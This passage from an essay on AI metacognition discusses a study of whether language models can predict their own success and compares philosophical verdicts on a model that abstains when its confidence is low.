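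Moran and Whiting's comparison of pairs of models avoids this problem. If one model predicts it can answer a question and another predicts it can't, the more confident one should do better. They measured this with a correlation from −1 to 1, which averaged 0.04 for general knowledge and 0.07 for maths. Outside maths, even this small effect disappeared when they compared models of similar overall accuracy.

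In maths, the effect came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then said yes. Moran and Whiting were looking for self-knowledge that does not depend on doing the task, so they discount these cases. Proust would have less reason to discount them, since she told Marshall that having to attempt a task to predict success is a central feature of metacognition.

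The study tested only monitoring. The models had no option to decline or delegate, so it provides no evidence about whether confidence affects control. A yes-or-no judgment also leaves out much of the information a model may have about its chances of success. On three of the six tests, a simple program that counted features of the model's reasoning, such as hedges, predicted success better than the model's own judgments did. The program had the advantage of learning from examples which features went with errors.

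The result therefore applies to models' statements before they answer, and does not rule out a more specific internal signal while they answer. GPT-4o's answer probabilities, for instance, predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did.

### Three verdicts on a model that abstains

Suppose a language model declines a question because its confidence is low, and steering its confidence upwards makes it answer.

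Proust's definition in terms of control and monitoring seems to cover this model if answering accurately counts as its informational goal and the control is its own. The second condition is less clearly met if a developer set the threshold. Proust also appeals to conscious feelings, so whether the model has metacognition remains open until someone can establish whether it has such feelings. The fifth chatbot, which always answers, would meet the capacity version only if its confidence would affect its choice once it had the option to refer patients.

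For Carruthers and Perner, the model's abstention does not establish metacognition, even if confidence strongly controls when the model abstains. The internal signal might represent only that two answers are almost equally likely, which is a fact about the answers. They would need evidence that the model represents its own state of knowledge. Moran and Whiting's result gives no sign of this in the models' yes-or-no judgments. A signal specific to one model would not be enough either, since the warm hand is specific to one man but represents nothing about his knowledge.

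If control is evidence for metacognition rather than part of its definition, the model's abstention is good evidence that it evaluates its answers. The steering result strengthens that evidence if the steering changed the model's confidence and did not act directly on its choice to abstain. The fifth chatbot could evaluate its answers equally well, but researchers would have to look for evidence outside its decisions about whether to answer.
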